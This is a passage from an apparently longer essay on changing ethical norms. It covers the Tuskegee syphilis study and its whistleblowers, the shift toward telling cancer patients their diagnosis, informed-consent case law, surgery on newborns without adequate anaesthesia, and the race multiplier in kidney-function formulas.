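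The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October. Their lawyers argue that discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" as lenders adopt AI (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Many commenters on the rule made a similar point about automated credit models, which can produce unequal results even when no one at the lender intends them.

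Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. A future CFPB could restore the test if the Court left the question open. If the Court ruled that the act does not allow it, only Congress could bring it back.

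## Consent in medical research and treatment

For much of the twentieth century, American doctors decided how much their patients and research subjects should know. Many believed bad news would harm the sick, and some researchers feared nobody would take part if they explained their studies. The rule now is informed consent, which means that a competent adult learns what a treatment or study involves and then decides whether to accept it. The US government made this binding on the research it funds only after a news agency exposed a study that had run for forty years. Doctors took about sixteen years to reverse their views on telling patients they had cancer.

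### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 399 men with the disease and a comparison group of 201 without it. The researchers wanted men in the latent stage, when syphilis causes no symptoms but can later damage the heart and brain. Health officials had recently run a treatment programme in the county, but the Depression ended its funding. According to Brandt's *Racism and Research* (1978), which draws on the officials' letters in the National Archives, they assumed that poor Black men would never get treatment anyway and described the county as a "ready-made situation" for observing the disease.

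The officials did not ask for consent. They told the men that they had "bad blood", a local term for syphilis and several other complaints, and promised free care. Brandt found that only this promise brought them in, which contradicted the assumption that the men did not want treatment. Most received an ineffective mercury ointment, and later tonics and aspirin. When the researchers wanted to do spinal punctures, which were painful and purely diagnostic, they wrote to the men offering a "last chance for special free treatment".

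The study was supposed to last six months, but in 1933 the officials decided to follow the men until they died and then perform autopsies. "We have no further interest in these patients until they die," one of them wrote. From 1935 a New York foundation, the Milbank Memorial Fund, paid $50 towards each burial to encourage families to agree to an autopsy.

The researchers also kept other doctors from treating the men. In 1934 they asked local Black physicians not to treat them, and later they gave doctors in the county lists of the men's names. When the Army drafted some of the men in 1941 and ordered them to start treatment, the Public Health Service gave the draft board 256 names to exempt from treatment, and the board agreed. Alabama law required doctors to report and treat venereal disease, but the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* says state and county health departments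 ignored the violations.

By 1943 penicillin was the preferred treatment for syphilis. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973), from the government's own inquiry, says the drug became generally available in 1952–53. The researchers never offered it to the infected men. According to Brandt, almost 30% of these men had obtained some penicillin elsewhere by 1952, but only 7.5% had received an adequate dose. One of the study's founders wrote to a colleague that he hoped antibiotics had not "interfered too much with this project".

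Defenders of the study have argued that the drugs of 1932 were toxic and that penicillin would have come too late for these men. The argument about penicillin has some merit, since doctors in the early 1950s disagreed about how much it helped in late syphilis. But in 1932 the service itself published a paper in favour of treating the latent stage. J. E. Moore, a co-author, estimated that treatment cut the risk of relapse, progression or death from 25–30% to about 5%. Moore still advised the Tuskegee researchers, on the theory that syphilis in Black patients was "almost a different disease".

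The study's own results undermined any hope that treatment was unnecessary. The first report, in 1936, found no sign of illness in 61% of the uninfected men but in only 16% of the infected ones. Brandt estimates that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of syphilis. The researchers continued for 36 years after the 1936 report, so a factual mistake about the disease cannot have been the main problem.

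### Objections to the people in charge

The researchers openly published 13 reports on the study in medical journals, and a CDC official quoted by Alabama Public Radio (2024) said the American medical community had "completely accepted" it. A few doctors protested. *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, by the philosopher Carl Elliott in The American Scholar, names Count Gibson of the Medical College of Virginia and Irwin Schatz, who had read one of the reports.

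Irwin Schatz, M.D., wrote to the article's senior author on 11 June 1965, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Enclusure with M38-8 of letter from Irwin Schatz, M.D*. In three sentences, reprinted by Portside, he said that he was "utterly astounded" that physicians would leave a potentially fatal disease untreated, and that those involved should "re-evaluate their moral judgments". The letter went to a co-author, Anne Yobs, at the federal agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was by then running the study. In a note attached to the letter, a researcher wrote that nobody else had complained and that she did not intend to reply, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Dr. Irwin Schatz Stand Against Racism Resonates Decades Later* (2013). The letter stayed in the files until the Wall Street Journal obtained it in 1972.

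Peter Buxtun was harder to ignore because he worked for the Public Health Service. His job was to trace people with venereal disease in San Francisco and persuade them to get tested and treated. He heard a colleague say that officials had been angry with a doctor for giving a sick man penicillin, because the man belonged to the Tuskegee study. Buxtun asked the CDC for its records on the study and received about ten reports. He then read about the trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, where the judges had set out a code that made voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

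In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, who headed the CDC's venereal disease work, and asked whether anyone had told the men what the study was. Brown drafted a reply saying that they were volunteers and could leave at any time, but apparently never sent it. In March 1967 he summoned Buxtun to Atlanta. There John Cutler, a senior official closely involved in the study, berated Buxtun and repeated that the men were volunteers. Buxtun responded by reading aloud an admission from one of Cutler's own reports that the men would not have cooperated without the burial money. In November 1968, after leaving the service, Buxtun wrote to Brown again to warn that an all-Black study was "political dynamite". Brown did not answer, but within three months the CDC held a formal review.

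### Why the 1969 review failed

The five reviewers met for three hours and ten minutes on 6 February 1969. They were three medical professors, Alabama's state health officer, and an employee of the Milbank Memorial Fund, which was still paying for the burials. CDC staff briefed them, as did Sidney Olansky, who co-wrote a 1955 report on the autopsies.

Their main medical argument against treatment was that penicillin can set off a violent reaction as it kills the bacteria, and that this reaction might kill men with damaged hearts. They agreed that nobody would ever repeat such a study, but thought there was more to learn from this one. "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it," one member said. They decided to treat only men who showed signs of active disease.

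One of the five disagreed. In *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, which he wrote as a member of the later inquiry, Katz cites a longer transcript in which this reviewer repeatedly insisted that the doctors had a moral duty to treat their patients. The others seem to have worried more about bad publicity. They took comfort in thinking that if the CDC cultivated the local medical society, "there would be no need to answer criticism".

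Conflicts of interest explain part of this failure. The CDC was judging its own study, supplied the facts, and framed the question as whether to stop or continue. That made the scientific value of more data the natural topic. The meeting summary covers how the study began, whether the men were available, and how they were faring, but not whether they had agreed to take part. Nobody attended on the men's behalf. The Ad Hoc Advisory Panel also criticized the shortage of lawyers and other people from outside medicine.

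Independence from the medical profession probably mattered even more than independence from the study. A committee of doctors with no connection to the study might have made the same decision, since thousands of physicians could have read the published reports and very few complained. Elliott points out that Buxtun was not a doctor, so nobody had trained him to defer to senior ones, and that his own superiors in San Francisco had no part in the study. Doctors who knew the field better had also learned to see untreated patients as a normal subject of research.

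Fear of punishment only partly explains the silence. Elliott describes an experiment in which an actor playing a scientist told Dutch students that a study of sensory deprivation had traumatized earlier subjects, then asked them to recruit friends for it. The students could report him anonymously to a research committee. Over 96% of a comparison group predicted that they would refuse or report him, but more than three-quarters of those who met him complied, and only a tenth reported him. The students had no medical training and little time to think, so they are an imperfect guide to doctors who had years to reconsider. But the experiment shows that people can go along with something harmful even when they could object without being punished.

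Written rules did not stop the Tuskegee study either. In 1966 the head of the Public Health Service issued guidelines on ethical research, but Katz found that the service never reviewed the study under them. In 1970 Yobs, who had received Schatz's letter, was one of two officials who separately recommended procedures for winding the study down. Another official, James Lucas, conceded that its findings would not "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis" but still recommended continuing it.

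### Exposure, settlement and apology

Buxtun had meanwhile been trying to interest journalists. He eventually showed his documents to Edith Lederer, a new reporter at the Associated Press, who passed them to a more experienced colleague, Jean Heller. Heller's story appeared on 25 July 1972. In August the government appointed an advisory panel, which in October recommended ending the study. Officials announced its end in November, about four months after Heller's story and seven years after Schatz's letter.

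Almost everything Heller's readers learned was already available in medical journals. As with the Quakers and slavery, the same facts and arguments led to change only when they reached a different audience. The timing also helped, since the public was already losing trust in official institutions and the civil rights movement had made it impossible to treat the men's race as a detail.

The panel had nine members, five of them Black. It concluded that the study had been "ethically unjustified" from the start and that the men should have had penicillin by 1953. Brandt thinks the panel was too gentle. He argues that its focus on the lack of informed consent implied that the men had knowingly volunteered for research, when the archives show that officials had lied to them about getting treatment. That is a fair criticism of the majority, but Katz wrote in his separate statement that the researchers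 had "exploited, manipulated, and deceived" the men.

The civil rights lawyer Fred Gray sued over the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1973, seeking $1.8 billion, and settled the next year for $10 million. The government also agreed to give the survivors lifetime medical care, which it extended to wives, widows and children in 1975. Nobody was prosecuted. On 16 May 1997, 65 years after the study began, President Clinton apologized at the White House in front of five of the six men still alive. In 1993, the president of the Milbank Memorial Fund had suggested a paper and a public meeting on the fund's role, but the board did not take up the idea. The fund did not apologize until October 2021.

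Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the health department began requiring voluntary informed consent in research it conducted or paid for. An institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of a study, also had to approve such research in advance. In 1979 the department published the Belmont Report, which based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

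Each review board must include at least one person who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. This requirement addresses the main weakness of the 1969 committee. However, one or two outsiders can easily be outnumbered, and many boards still belong to the institutions whose research they review. Elliott also writes that the federal oversight system has no formal procedure for handling whistleblowers' complaints.

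### What doctors told cancer patients

Doctors had been keeping bad news from patients since antiquity. *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* (Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit, 2023) quotes Hippocrates' advice to conceal "most things" from the patient. The American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes held that patients had no more right to all of a doctor's knowledge than to all the medicine in his bag. Worthington Hooker, another American doctor, objected in the mid-nineteenth century that lying to patients was wrong, and he doubted that the truth hurt them. But in its 1940 code, the American Medical Association still told doctors to give timely notice of dangerous symptoms to the patient's friends.

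Surveys of American doctors show how long this attitude lasted and how quickly it then changed. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* (Aljubran, 2010) summarizes the early surveys, the last of them by Donald Oken. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues repeated Oken's questionnaire at a university hospital.

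| Survey | Doctors | Policy on telling patients they had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1953 | 442 | 31% always told them |
| 1960 | 5,000 | 16% always told them |
| Oken, Chicago, 1961 | 219 | 90% generally did not tell them |
| Novack and colleagues, 1977, published in 1979 | 264 of the 699 asked | 97% preferred to tell them |

The comparison between 1961 and 1977 is imperfect because the two groups of doctors worked in different hospitals and only 38% of the second group replied. Those who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply. But the low response rate could not explain the whole change. Even if every doctor who did not reply had opposed telling patients, 37% of the whole staff would still have favoured it, compared with about 10% of Oken's sample. More seriously, both surveys relied on doctors' own reports of what they did or preferred.

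Both generations of doctors gave clinical experience as the main reason for their opposite policies, but they cannot both have learned the right answer from it. A doctor who always or never tells patients cannot see how they would have fared under the opposite policy. Such experience therefore tends to confirm whatever policy the doctor already follows, much as the FHA's forecasts about house prices helped to make themselves true. The profession had adopted a better norm but had not become better at testing its norms, and the doctors of 1977 said they were less likely than Oken's to change their policy or be swayed by research.

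Doctors had had reason to reconsider for years. In surveys of the American public in 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60% and 64% said that a doctor should tell a person who has cancer. Aljubran treats this as similar to the doctors' view, but it is far above Oken's figure of 10% for doctors. The share of cancer patients who want to know has often exceeded 90%, according to *Talking to patients about cancer* in the BMJ.

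Aljubran attributes the change to the revelations at Nuremberg, the rights movements of the 1950s and 1960s, and better treatments for cancer. Nuremberg alone cannot explain the timing, because Oken's doctors answered his survey more than a decade after the trials. Better treatment probably mattered more. Once doctors could offer a choice between surgery, radiation and drugs, it became hard to treat patients without explaining why. Newer doctors had also learned a different rule, since the 1977 respondents gave more weight to medical school and hospital training. But a medical career lasts about forty years, so many of the doctors practising in 1961 were still working in 1977. Unless the two hospitals were very different, some of those doctors must have changed their minds.

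Telling patients the truth was an easier change to make than those in lending, slavery and marriage law. A doctor could start the next morning without waiting for a council or a legislature, and lost no property or income by doing so. In 1972 the American Hospital Association endorsed a Patient's Bill of Rights, which, according to the encyclopedia article *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of*, marked the shift in opinion. Some dishonesty continued. In a 2009 survey of 1,891 American physicians, a tenth had told a patient something untrue in the previous year (I.M. Matters, 2012).

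### The law of informed consent

Courts recognized the right to refuse an operation long before they decided what a doctor must explain. In Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital (1914), a woman said she had agreed only to an examination under ether, but the surgeon had removed a tumour. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every competent adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". She lost anyway, because New York law did not hold a charitable hospital responsible for what its doctors did.

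Consent means little if the patient does not know the risks. Salgo v. Stanford (1957) concerned a man whose legs were paralysed after doctors injected dye into his aorta to examine it. A California appeal court held that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs for an intelligent decision, and it introduced the phrase "informed consent". But it also let doctors use discretion in discussing risks, so a doctor who feared alarming a patient could still say rather little about them.

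Courts usually judged whether a doctor had told a patient enough by asking what other doctors would have disclosed. This standard could fail to protect patients, because if most doctors kept quiet about a risk, a doctor who did the same would meet it. In Canterbury v. Spence, decided in May 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that approach. The surgeon had not mentioned a roughly 1% risk of paralysis before operating on a young man's back. The court held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision. Many American states adopted this test, but many others kept the professional standard.

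In Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital (1985), British judges mostly declined to follow the American test. Amy Sidaway's surgeon had not warned her that her operation carried a less than 1% risk of damaging her spinal cord. She lost, chiefly because a responsible body of doctors would not have warned her either. Lord Scarman argued for a test based on what the patient would want to know.

The UK Supreme Court adopted such a test thirty years later, in Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not usually mention this risk because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. The court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position,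 or this particular patient, would think significant. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had been telling them to share such information for years before the ruling.

The courts let doctors withhold information that would seriously harm the patient. The doctrine also works only for people who can understand and answer, which excludes patients such as newborns.

### Is disclosure a local value?

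One objection is that American doctors and judges have mistaken their own culture's love of independence for a universal duty. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) provides the best-known evidence for this objection. The team interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, and asked what should happen when a doctor finds that a person has incurable cancer.

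| Group | Doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | Doctor should tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. Many of the Korean and Mexican Americans wanted relatives to hear the news and carry the burden of deciding. Blackhall and colleagues argue that forcing information on such patients would be another version of "doctor knows best".

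The survey is good evidence against telling patients everything regardless of their wishes, but it does not support going back to concealment. Almost half of the Korean Americans thought the patient should know, and a doctor who relied on ethnicity to decide whether to tell them would wrong them. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured disclosing the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the rest. Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to receive the information themselves or leave it to their families. It makes sense to ask before the test results arrive, because asking afterwards may itself reveal bad news.

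The interviewers asked about a hypothetical patient, and people may want more information for themselves than they think others can bear. Aljubran reports one Saudi survey in which 75% of 249 physicians preferred to talk to a seriously ill patient's close relatives rather than to the patient, and another in which 113 of 114 cancer patients wanted to know everything. The second survey was small and came from one teaching hospital, but *Breaking bad news* (Tse, Chong and Fok, 2004) describes a similar gap in Hong Kong, where many families object to disclosure although most people in a population survey wanted it.

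Doctors in more than one culture have concealed diagnoses from patients. *In the Literature* (1999) describes a 1991 Italian study of 1,171 women with breast cancer, in which only 47% said that anyone had told them they had cancer. American doctors were even more secretive in 1961. If disclosure is now an American value, it is a recent one, and most American doctors once rejected it for the same reasons that doctors and families elsewhere still give.

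### Examinations under anaesthesia

Part of the old norm survived in teaching hospitals. Medical students have long learned to do pelvic examinations by practising on women who were unconscious for surgery, often without their specific consent. Hospitals relied on general forms saying that trainees might take part in a patient's care. Some students practised rectal and prostate examinations in the same way. Few patients complained, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot object and usually never finds out.

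Some teachers defended these examinations by saying that students need practice and that too many patients would refuse if asked. Students do need practice, but a hospital cannot claim that patients have implicitly agreed to something it expects them to refuse. Doctors also cannot appeal to the patient's medical interests, which they used to justify concealing cancer diagnoses, because the examination does nothing for her treatment.

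On 1 April 2024 the US health department told hospitals they must obtain informed consent before students or other trainees perform breast, pelvic, prostate or rectal examinations for teaching, particularly on patients under anaesthesia. Hospitals that do not comply risk losing their funding from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. California had banned unauthorized pelvic examinations of unconscious patients in 2003, and more than twenty states now have laws on the subject, though some cover only pelvic examinations. Patients in other states depend mainly on the federal guidance, which interprets an existing regulation. A later administration could withdraw that guidance without a vote in Congress.

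## Operating on newborns without anaesthesia

In the early 1980s, surgeons in many hospitals operated on newborn babies who could not move but could probably still feel pain. The anaesthetist gave the baby a drug that paralyses the muscles, sometimes with nitrous oxide (laughing gas), and little or nothing else. According to *Pain in the Neonate*, by the American anaesthetist Donald Tyler (1988), some hospitals had used the paralysing drug alone, which does not relieve pain. Most had stopped on ethical grounds by 1988, though Tyler thought a few might not have. The "Liverpool technique", which added nitrous oxide and oxygen, was still a standard method. Nitrous oxide relieves pain but cannot reliably keep a patient unconscious. About half of adults who have surgery this way remember something that happened during it.

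### Two reasons for withholding anaesthetics

Doctors defended the practice by saying that newborns do not feel pain and that anaesthetics might kill them. The first reason is an empirical claim, while the second combines an estimate of the danger with a view of how much danger is worth accepting to prevent suffering.

In a book published in 1656, the Basel surgeon Felix Würtz argued that newborns must feel pain more than adults because their flesh is so tender. Doctors came to doubt that babies feel pain after the anatomist Paul Flechsig found that many of a baby's nerves lack myelin, a fatty coating that speeds up signals, and concluded that these nerves did not work. Later researchers pricked newborns with pins, saw a "diffuse body movement" instead of a deliberate withdrawal, and concluded that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was not involved. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate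 and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey 1988), a review first published in 1987, points out that adults also feel pain through nerve fibres with little or no myelin. Signals travel more slowly without it, but they have a shorter distance to cover in a baby.

Some doctors argued that babies would not remember the pain. Tyler answers that newborns can learn by conditioning, so an experience they cannot recall may still affect their later behaviour. That is true, but the argument would fail even if forgotten pain had no later effects. Few adults would agree to surgery without anaesthesia on the grounds that a drug would make them forget it afterwards. The claim that forgotten pain does not matter is a moral one, and doctors did not apply it to adults.

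The argument that anaesthesia was too risky for newborns was better, because halothane, a common anaesthetic gas, weakens the heart more in newborns than in older patients. Newborns also clear opioids (drugs related to morphine) slowly, which can build up and stop their breathing. But in 1981 Robinson and Gregory showed that doctors could safely anaesthetize premature babies with an opioid. They said they tried it because of "philosophic objections" to the usual practice, which makes their paper one of the earlier recorded objections from within the profession. Textbooks on anaesthesia for children also recommended proper anaesthesia for newborns, yet Anand and Hickey found that many doctors still gave little or none.

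The two justifications reinforced each other. Doctors who thought newborns felt nothing had no reason to accept any risk to relieve pain, and fear of the drugs gave doctors little incentive to look for signs of pain.

### What Jill Lawson found in the records

Jeffrey Lawson was a premature baby who weighed 1 pound 11 ounces. In 1985 surgeons tied off his ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes soon after birth. His neonatologist had assured his mother, Jill, that he would be given an anaesthetic. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001), he received only pancuronium, a paralysing drug. He died about a month later, and his mother learned from his medical records that he had not been anaesthetised.

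Lawson questioned the anaesthetist, who replied, by Lawson's account, that Jeffrey had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics and that in any case nobody had ever shown her that premature babies feel pain. The anaesthetist gave both of the usual justifications and admitted no mistake. Lawson then took her complaint to professional organizations and the press. The Washington Post covered the story in August 1986, and other parents came forward with similar accounts. Citizendium's *Pain in babies* notes that The New York Times ran the headline "Infants' Sense of Pain Is Recognized, Finally" in late 1987.

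Adults whose doctors hid a diagnosis from them could at least ask questions. Jeffrey needed a proxy to complain on his behalf, and his mother was well placed to do it because she could get his records and nobody could tell her it was none of her business. But relying on parents was an unreliable way to find the error. Parents were not in the operating theatre, and staff had told Lawson the opposite of what happened. Parents whose babies recovered had less reason to read the records, so many probably never found out. A parent's testimony also could not establish that newborns feel pain.

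### Evidence that did not depend on speech

Doctors usually find out about pain by asking the patient. *What Is Pain?* (Bourke, 2013) quotes the Victorian physician Peter Mere Latham, who held that doctors must always accept the patient's own evidence that he is in pain. This rule protects adults from sceptical doctors, but it does not help babies, who cannot speak and whose crying is not a dependable substitute. Kanwaljeet Anand told a reporter for the Los Angeles Times (1987) that premature babies may be too weak to cry or flinch, and that a tube in the throat can silence those who try. A paralysing drug prevents movement altogether. The surgeon therefore saw a still, quiet baby whether or not the baby was in pain, and so missed the best evidence against operating without anaesthesia.

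A paralysed baby still releases stress hormones, which doctors can measure in the blood. *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) reports a study of 16 premature babies who were having the same operation as Jeffrey Lawson. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid.

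Levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline, several other hormones, blood sugar and lactate changed significantly more in the babies who had no fentanyl. Urine tests on the second and third days after surgery showed that these babies were also breaking down more muscle. Tyler explains that wounds heal poorly while the body is consuming its own tissue. These babies also had circulatory and metabolic complications.

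The trial did not prove that the babies consciously felt pain, because surgery can raise stress hormones even in an unconscious patient. Anand and Hickey concede that "nociceptive activity", the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli, is strictly a better term than "pain". But doctors had withheld opioids to keep babies safe, and in the trial the babies without opioids did worse. Even a doctor who thought that newborns felt nothing now had a reason to give them fentanyl. With only eight babies in each group, the researchers said just that fentanyl "may be associated" with a better outcome.

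Studies of circumcision addressed felt pain more directly. Anand and Hickey describe a randomized study in which 90% of circumcised newborns showed changes in behaviour for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised ones. In a similar study, babies given a local anaesthetic did not show these changes. A local anaesthetic blocks the nerves but leaves the baby awake, so handling and restraint cannot easily explain the difference.

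The fentanyl trial caused an outcry in Britain. Tyler reports that accusations of experimenting on helpless infants led to a parliamentary investigation, and that letters to The Lancet called the comparison group's anaesthetic inadequate. The researchers replied that it was widely accepted. The anaesthetic was both inadequate and in routine use, and people objected only when it was used in an experiment. The trial was possible only because the old practice was still normal. Once doctors agree that babies need opioids during surgery, they cannot ethically withhold them from half the babies in a study.

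In 1992 Anand and Hickey published a trial of 45 newborns having heart surgery. Fifteen received fairly light anaesthesia with halothane and morphine, and 30 received high doses of sufentanil, another opioid, followed by more opioids after the operation. Four of the 15 died and none of the 30 did. If the treatments had been equally safe, the chance of all four deaths falling in the smaller group would have been about 0.9%. The trial is strong evidence against the fear that deep anaesthesia in itself would kill sick newborns, although four deaths are few and the comparison was with light anaesthesia rather than none.

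### The 1987 statements

In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors now had reasonably safe ways to give newborns anaesthesia and pain relief during surgery, and should use them under the same guidelines as for any other high-risk patient. Its committees on newborns and on drugs prepared the statement with its sections on anaesthesiology and surgery. An editorial in the journal Anesthesiology also argued that premature babies need anaesthesia.

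The academy's statement best marks the formal reversal, six years after Robinson and Gregory's paper and about two years after Jeffrey's operation. When the practice was adopted is much less certain, because it grew out of scientific opinion and no institution ever ordered it. The academy based its advice on the methods that had become available, which made the change look like technical progress and not the correction of a wrong. Something closer to recognition came in 1996, with an award named after Jeffrey for advocacy in children's pain relief. The American Pain Society's *2018 Jeffrey Lawson Award for Advocacy in Children's Pain Relief* (2018) credits his mother with bringing the practice to the attention of professional organizations.

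Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives the trial and Jeffrey's story equal credit for the change. In the United States the story probably mattered more at first. Tyler writes that information "unrelated to Anand's study" raised the concern there that led the academy to act. He does not say what the information was, but the Lawson case is the obvious candidate. The trial mattered because it weakened the profession's best defence, which was that stronger drugs would have put babies such as Lawson's son in greater danger.

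### How common the practice was

Not everyone accepts that newborns routinely had surgery without anaesthesia. In 1991 a newspaper article claimed that, until a few years earlier, almost all premature babies who had surgery were given no anaesthetic. The assistant director of a newborn unit in Long Beach, California, called this "totally baseless" in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, printed as *Search for Relief From Pain*. The letter said that staff in any American newborn intensive care unit could have given accurate information on the subject for the past 15 years, and that infants in the assistant director's care had received adequate anaesthesia. But an article carried by the University of Oxford quotes a witness, Eriksson, who recalls open-heart operations on babies without any anaesthesia or pain medication.

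Distinguishing "no anaesthesia" from "too little anaesthesia" makes these accounts easier to reconcile. Tyler's description suggests that by the late 1980s surgery under a paralysing drug alone had become unusual, while the Liverpool technique was common. A doctor who used nitrous oxide could honestly say that every baby received an anaesthetic. The article therefore probably exaggerated, but the letter is weak evidence that most babies had enough pain relief.

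The best survey from the period is *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988), by Purcell-Jones, Dorman and Sumner. They wrote to all 66 members of the specialist association for Britain and Ireland, and 60 replied. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, yet they were reluctant to prescribe painkillers. These were the doctors best trained to treat pain in babies, so undertreatment was probably not confined to a few backward hospitals. The survey does not show how many babies had surgery without adequate anaesthesia.

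### Was the error factual or moral?

The 1988 survey allows a rough check on whether the norm outlasted the factual belief behind it, which would make the error at least partly moral. Okonkwo, Okolo and Omoigberale (2023), in *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, report that no more than 13% of the anaesthetists surveyed thought newborns felt no pain, so for most of them a mistaken belief about pain cannot explain the reluctance to treat it. The review article *Fetal Pain* likewise says that clinicians of the 1980s cited the risks of opiates "rather than evidence of insensitivity". That is too strong a claim about the whole profession, because Anand and Hickey found that the belief that newborns could not feel pain was widespread.

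Much of the remaining reluctance concerned pain after surgery, when a baby may be breathing without a machine and an opioid could stop that breathing, so it was not necessarily a moral failing. Tyler himself thought doctors still lacked safe methods of treating this pain. Continuing to withhold opioids during surgery is harder to excuse, because a machine was already breathing for the baby, which made the danger smaller, and doctors had had evidence of a safe method since 1981. Doctors accept some risk from anaesthetics to spare adults pain, but many seem to have given the same pain less weight in a newborn.

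Surgical practice changed once doctors had both the facts and a safe method. When researchers repeated the British and Irish survey seven years later, every anaesthetist agreed that newborns feel pain. *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management* reports that 96.2% of the physicians surveyed in 2000, and 99.1% in 2019, said they gave pain relief or sedation after major surgery. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that surgical practice had largely changed within about 13 years of the academy's statement.

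### Painful procedures today

Babies in intensive care still undergo many smaller procedures without pain relief, including heel pricks for blood, tube insertions and eye examinations. In 1997 Johnston, Collinge and colleagues reported that in one week staff carried out 2,134 invasive procedures on 239 babies and gave a painkiller specifically for only 0.8% of the procedures. Slater, Hartley and colleagues reported in *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* (2017) that a baby in intensive care has about ten painful procedures a day and gets specific relief for fewer than a quarter of them, even if holding the baby against the mother's skin counts as relief. Fewer than 40% of British newborn units had a written protocol for pain in minor procedures.

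Disbelief in newborn pain explains some of this gap in some places. *Neonatal pain management practices in Somali region of Ethiopia* reports a 2023 survey in which 44.3% of staff disagreed that newborns and children feel pain as adults do. But Okonkwo and colleagues found that 98.3% of 233 Nigerian doctors believed that newborns feel pain, while only 32.2% thought newborns needed pain relief for a heel prick and 16.7% for taking blood from a vein.

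Doctors also lack good drugs for these procedures. Slater and colleagues planned a trial that would give 156 premature babies either oral morphine or a placebo before a heel prick and an eye examination. *Analgesic efficacy and safety of morphine*, by Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues, reports that the trial stopped after 31 babies because morphine caused serious breathing problems and showed no sign of relieving pain. The old fear of opioids was therefore partly right, at least for babies breathing on their own. That fear does not explain why staff so often omit swaddling, breastfeeding or skin contact, which carry little risk. Some units are short of staff, and Okonkwo and colleagues point out that Nigerian hospitals are struggling to keep babies alive at all. In richer hospitals, the more likely explanation is that staff consider brief pain in a newborn minor, even though they no longer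 doubt that it is real.

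## The race adjustment in the kidney-function formula

From 1999 until 2021, the standard American formulas for kidney function gave a Black patient a healthier score than a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. Because software did the calculation, many doctors who relied on the scores did not know they were adjusted for race, whereas surgeons who operated on newborns without anaesthetics knew which drugs they were withholding.

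The formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring GFR directly is too laborious for routine care because staff must inject a tracer and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories instead estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up as the kidneys fail. A healthy young adult has a GFR of about 120 or 130. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if GFR stays below 60 for three months. In the United States, a patient can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once it falls to 20.

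### Where the multiplier came from

The first widely used formula came from a trial of diet and blood pressure treatment in 1,628 people with kidney disease. The researchers had measured each patient's GFR and looked for the combination of variables that best predicted it. Black patients tended to have more creatinine in their blood than other patients with the same GFR, so a formula that ignored race underestimated their kidney function. Multiplying their results by 1.18 removed the average error. Only 197 of the patients were African American, and Levey, Coresh and colleagues acknowledge in *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values* (2006) that staff had classified them "without explicit criteria, probably by examination of skin color".

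A simpler version followed in 2000. As Levey and colleagues later adapted it to standardized creatinine tests, it reads:

GFR = 175 × creatinine⁻¹·¹⁵⁴ × age⁻⁰·²⁰³ × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate formula, based on data from 8,254 people, which lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

Even the smaller multiplier could decide whether someone qualified for waiting time. A white patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 could start to gain time on the list, but for a Black patient the 2009 formula raised the same estimate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), above the cutoff of 20. A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) to qualify. If it was falling by 2 points a year, that took about 16 months longer than falling to 20. Waiting time also begins when a patient starts dialysis,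 so the adjustment did the most harm to people who could have joined the list before they needed it.

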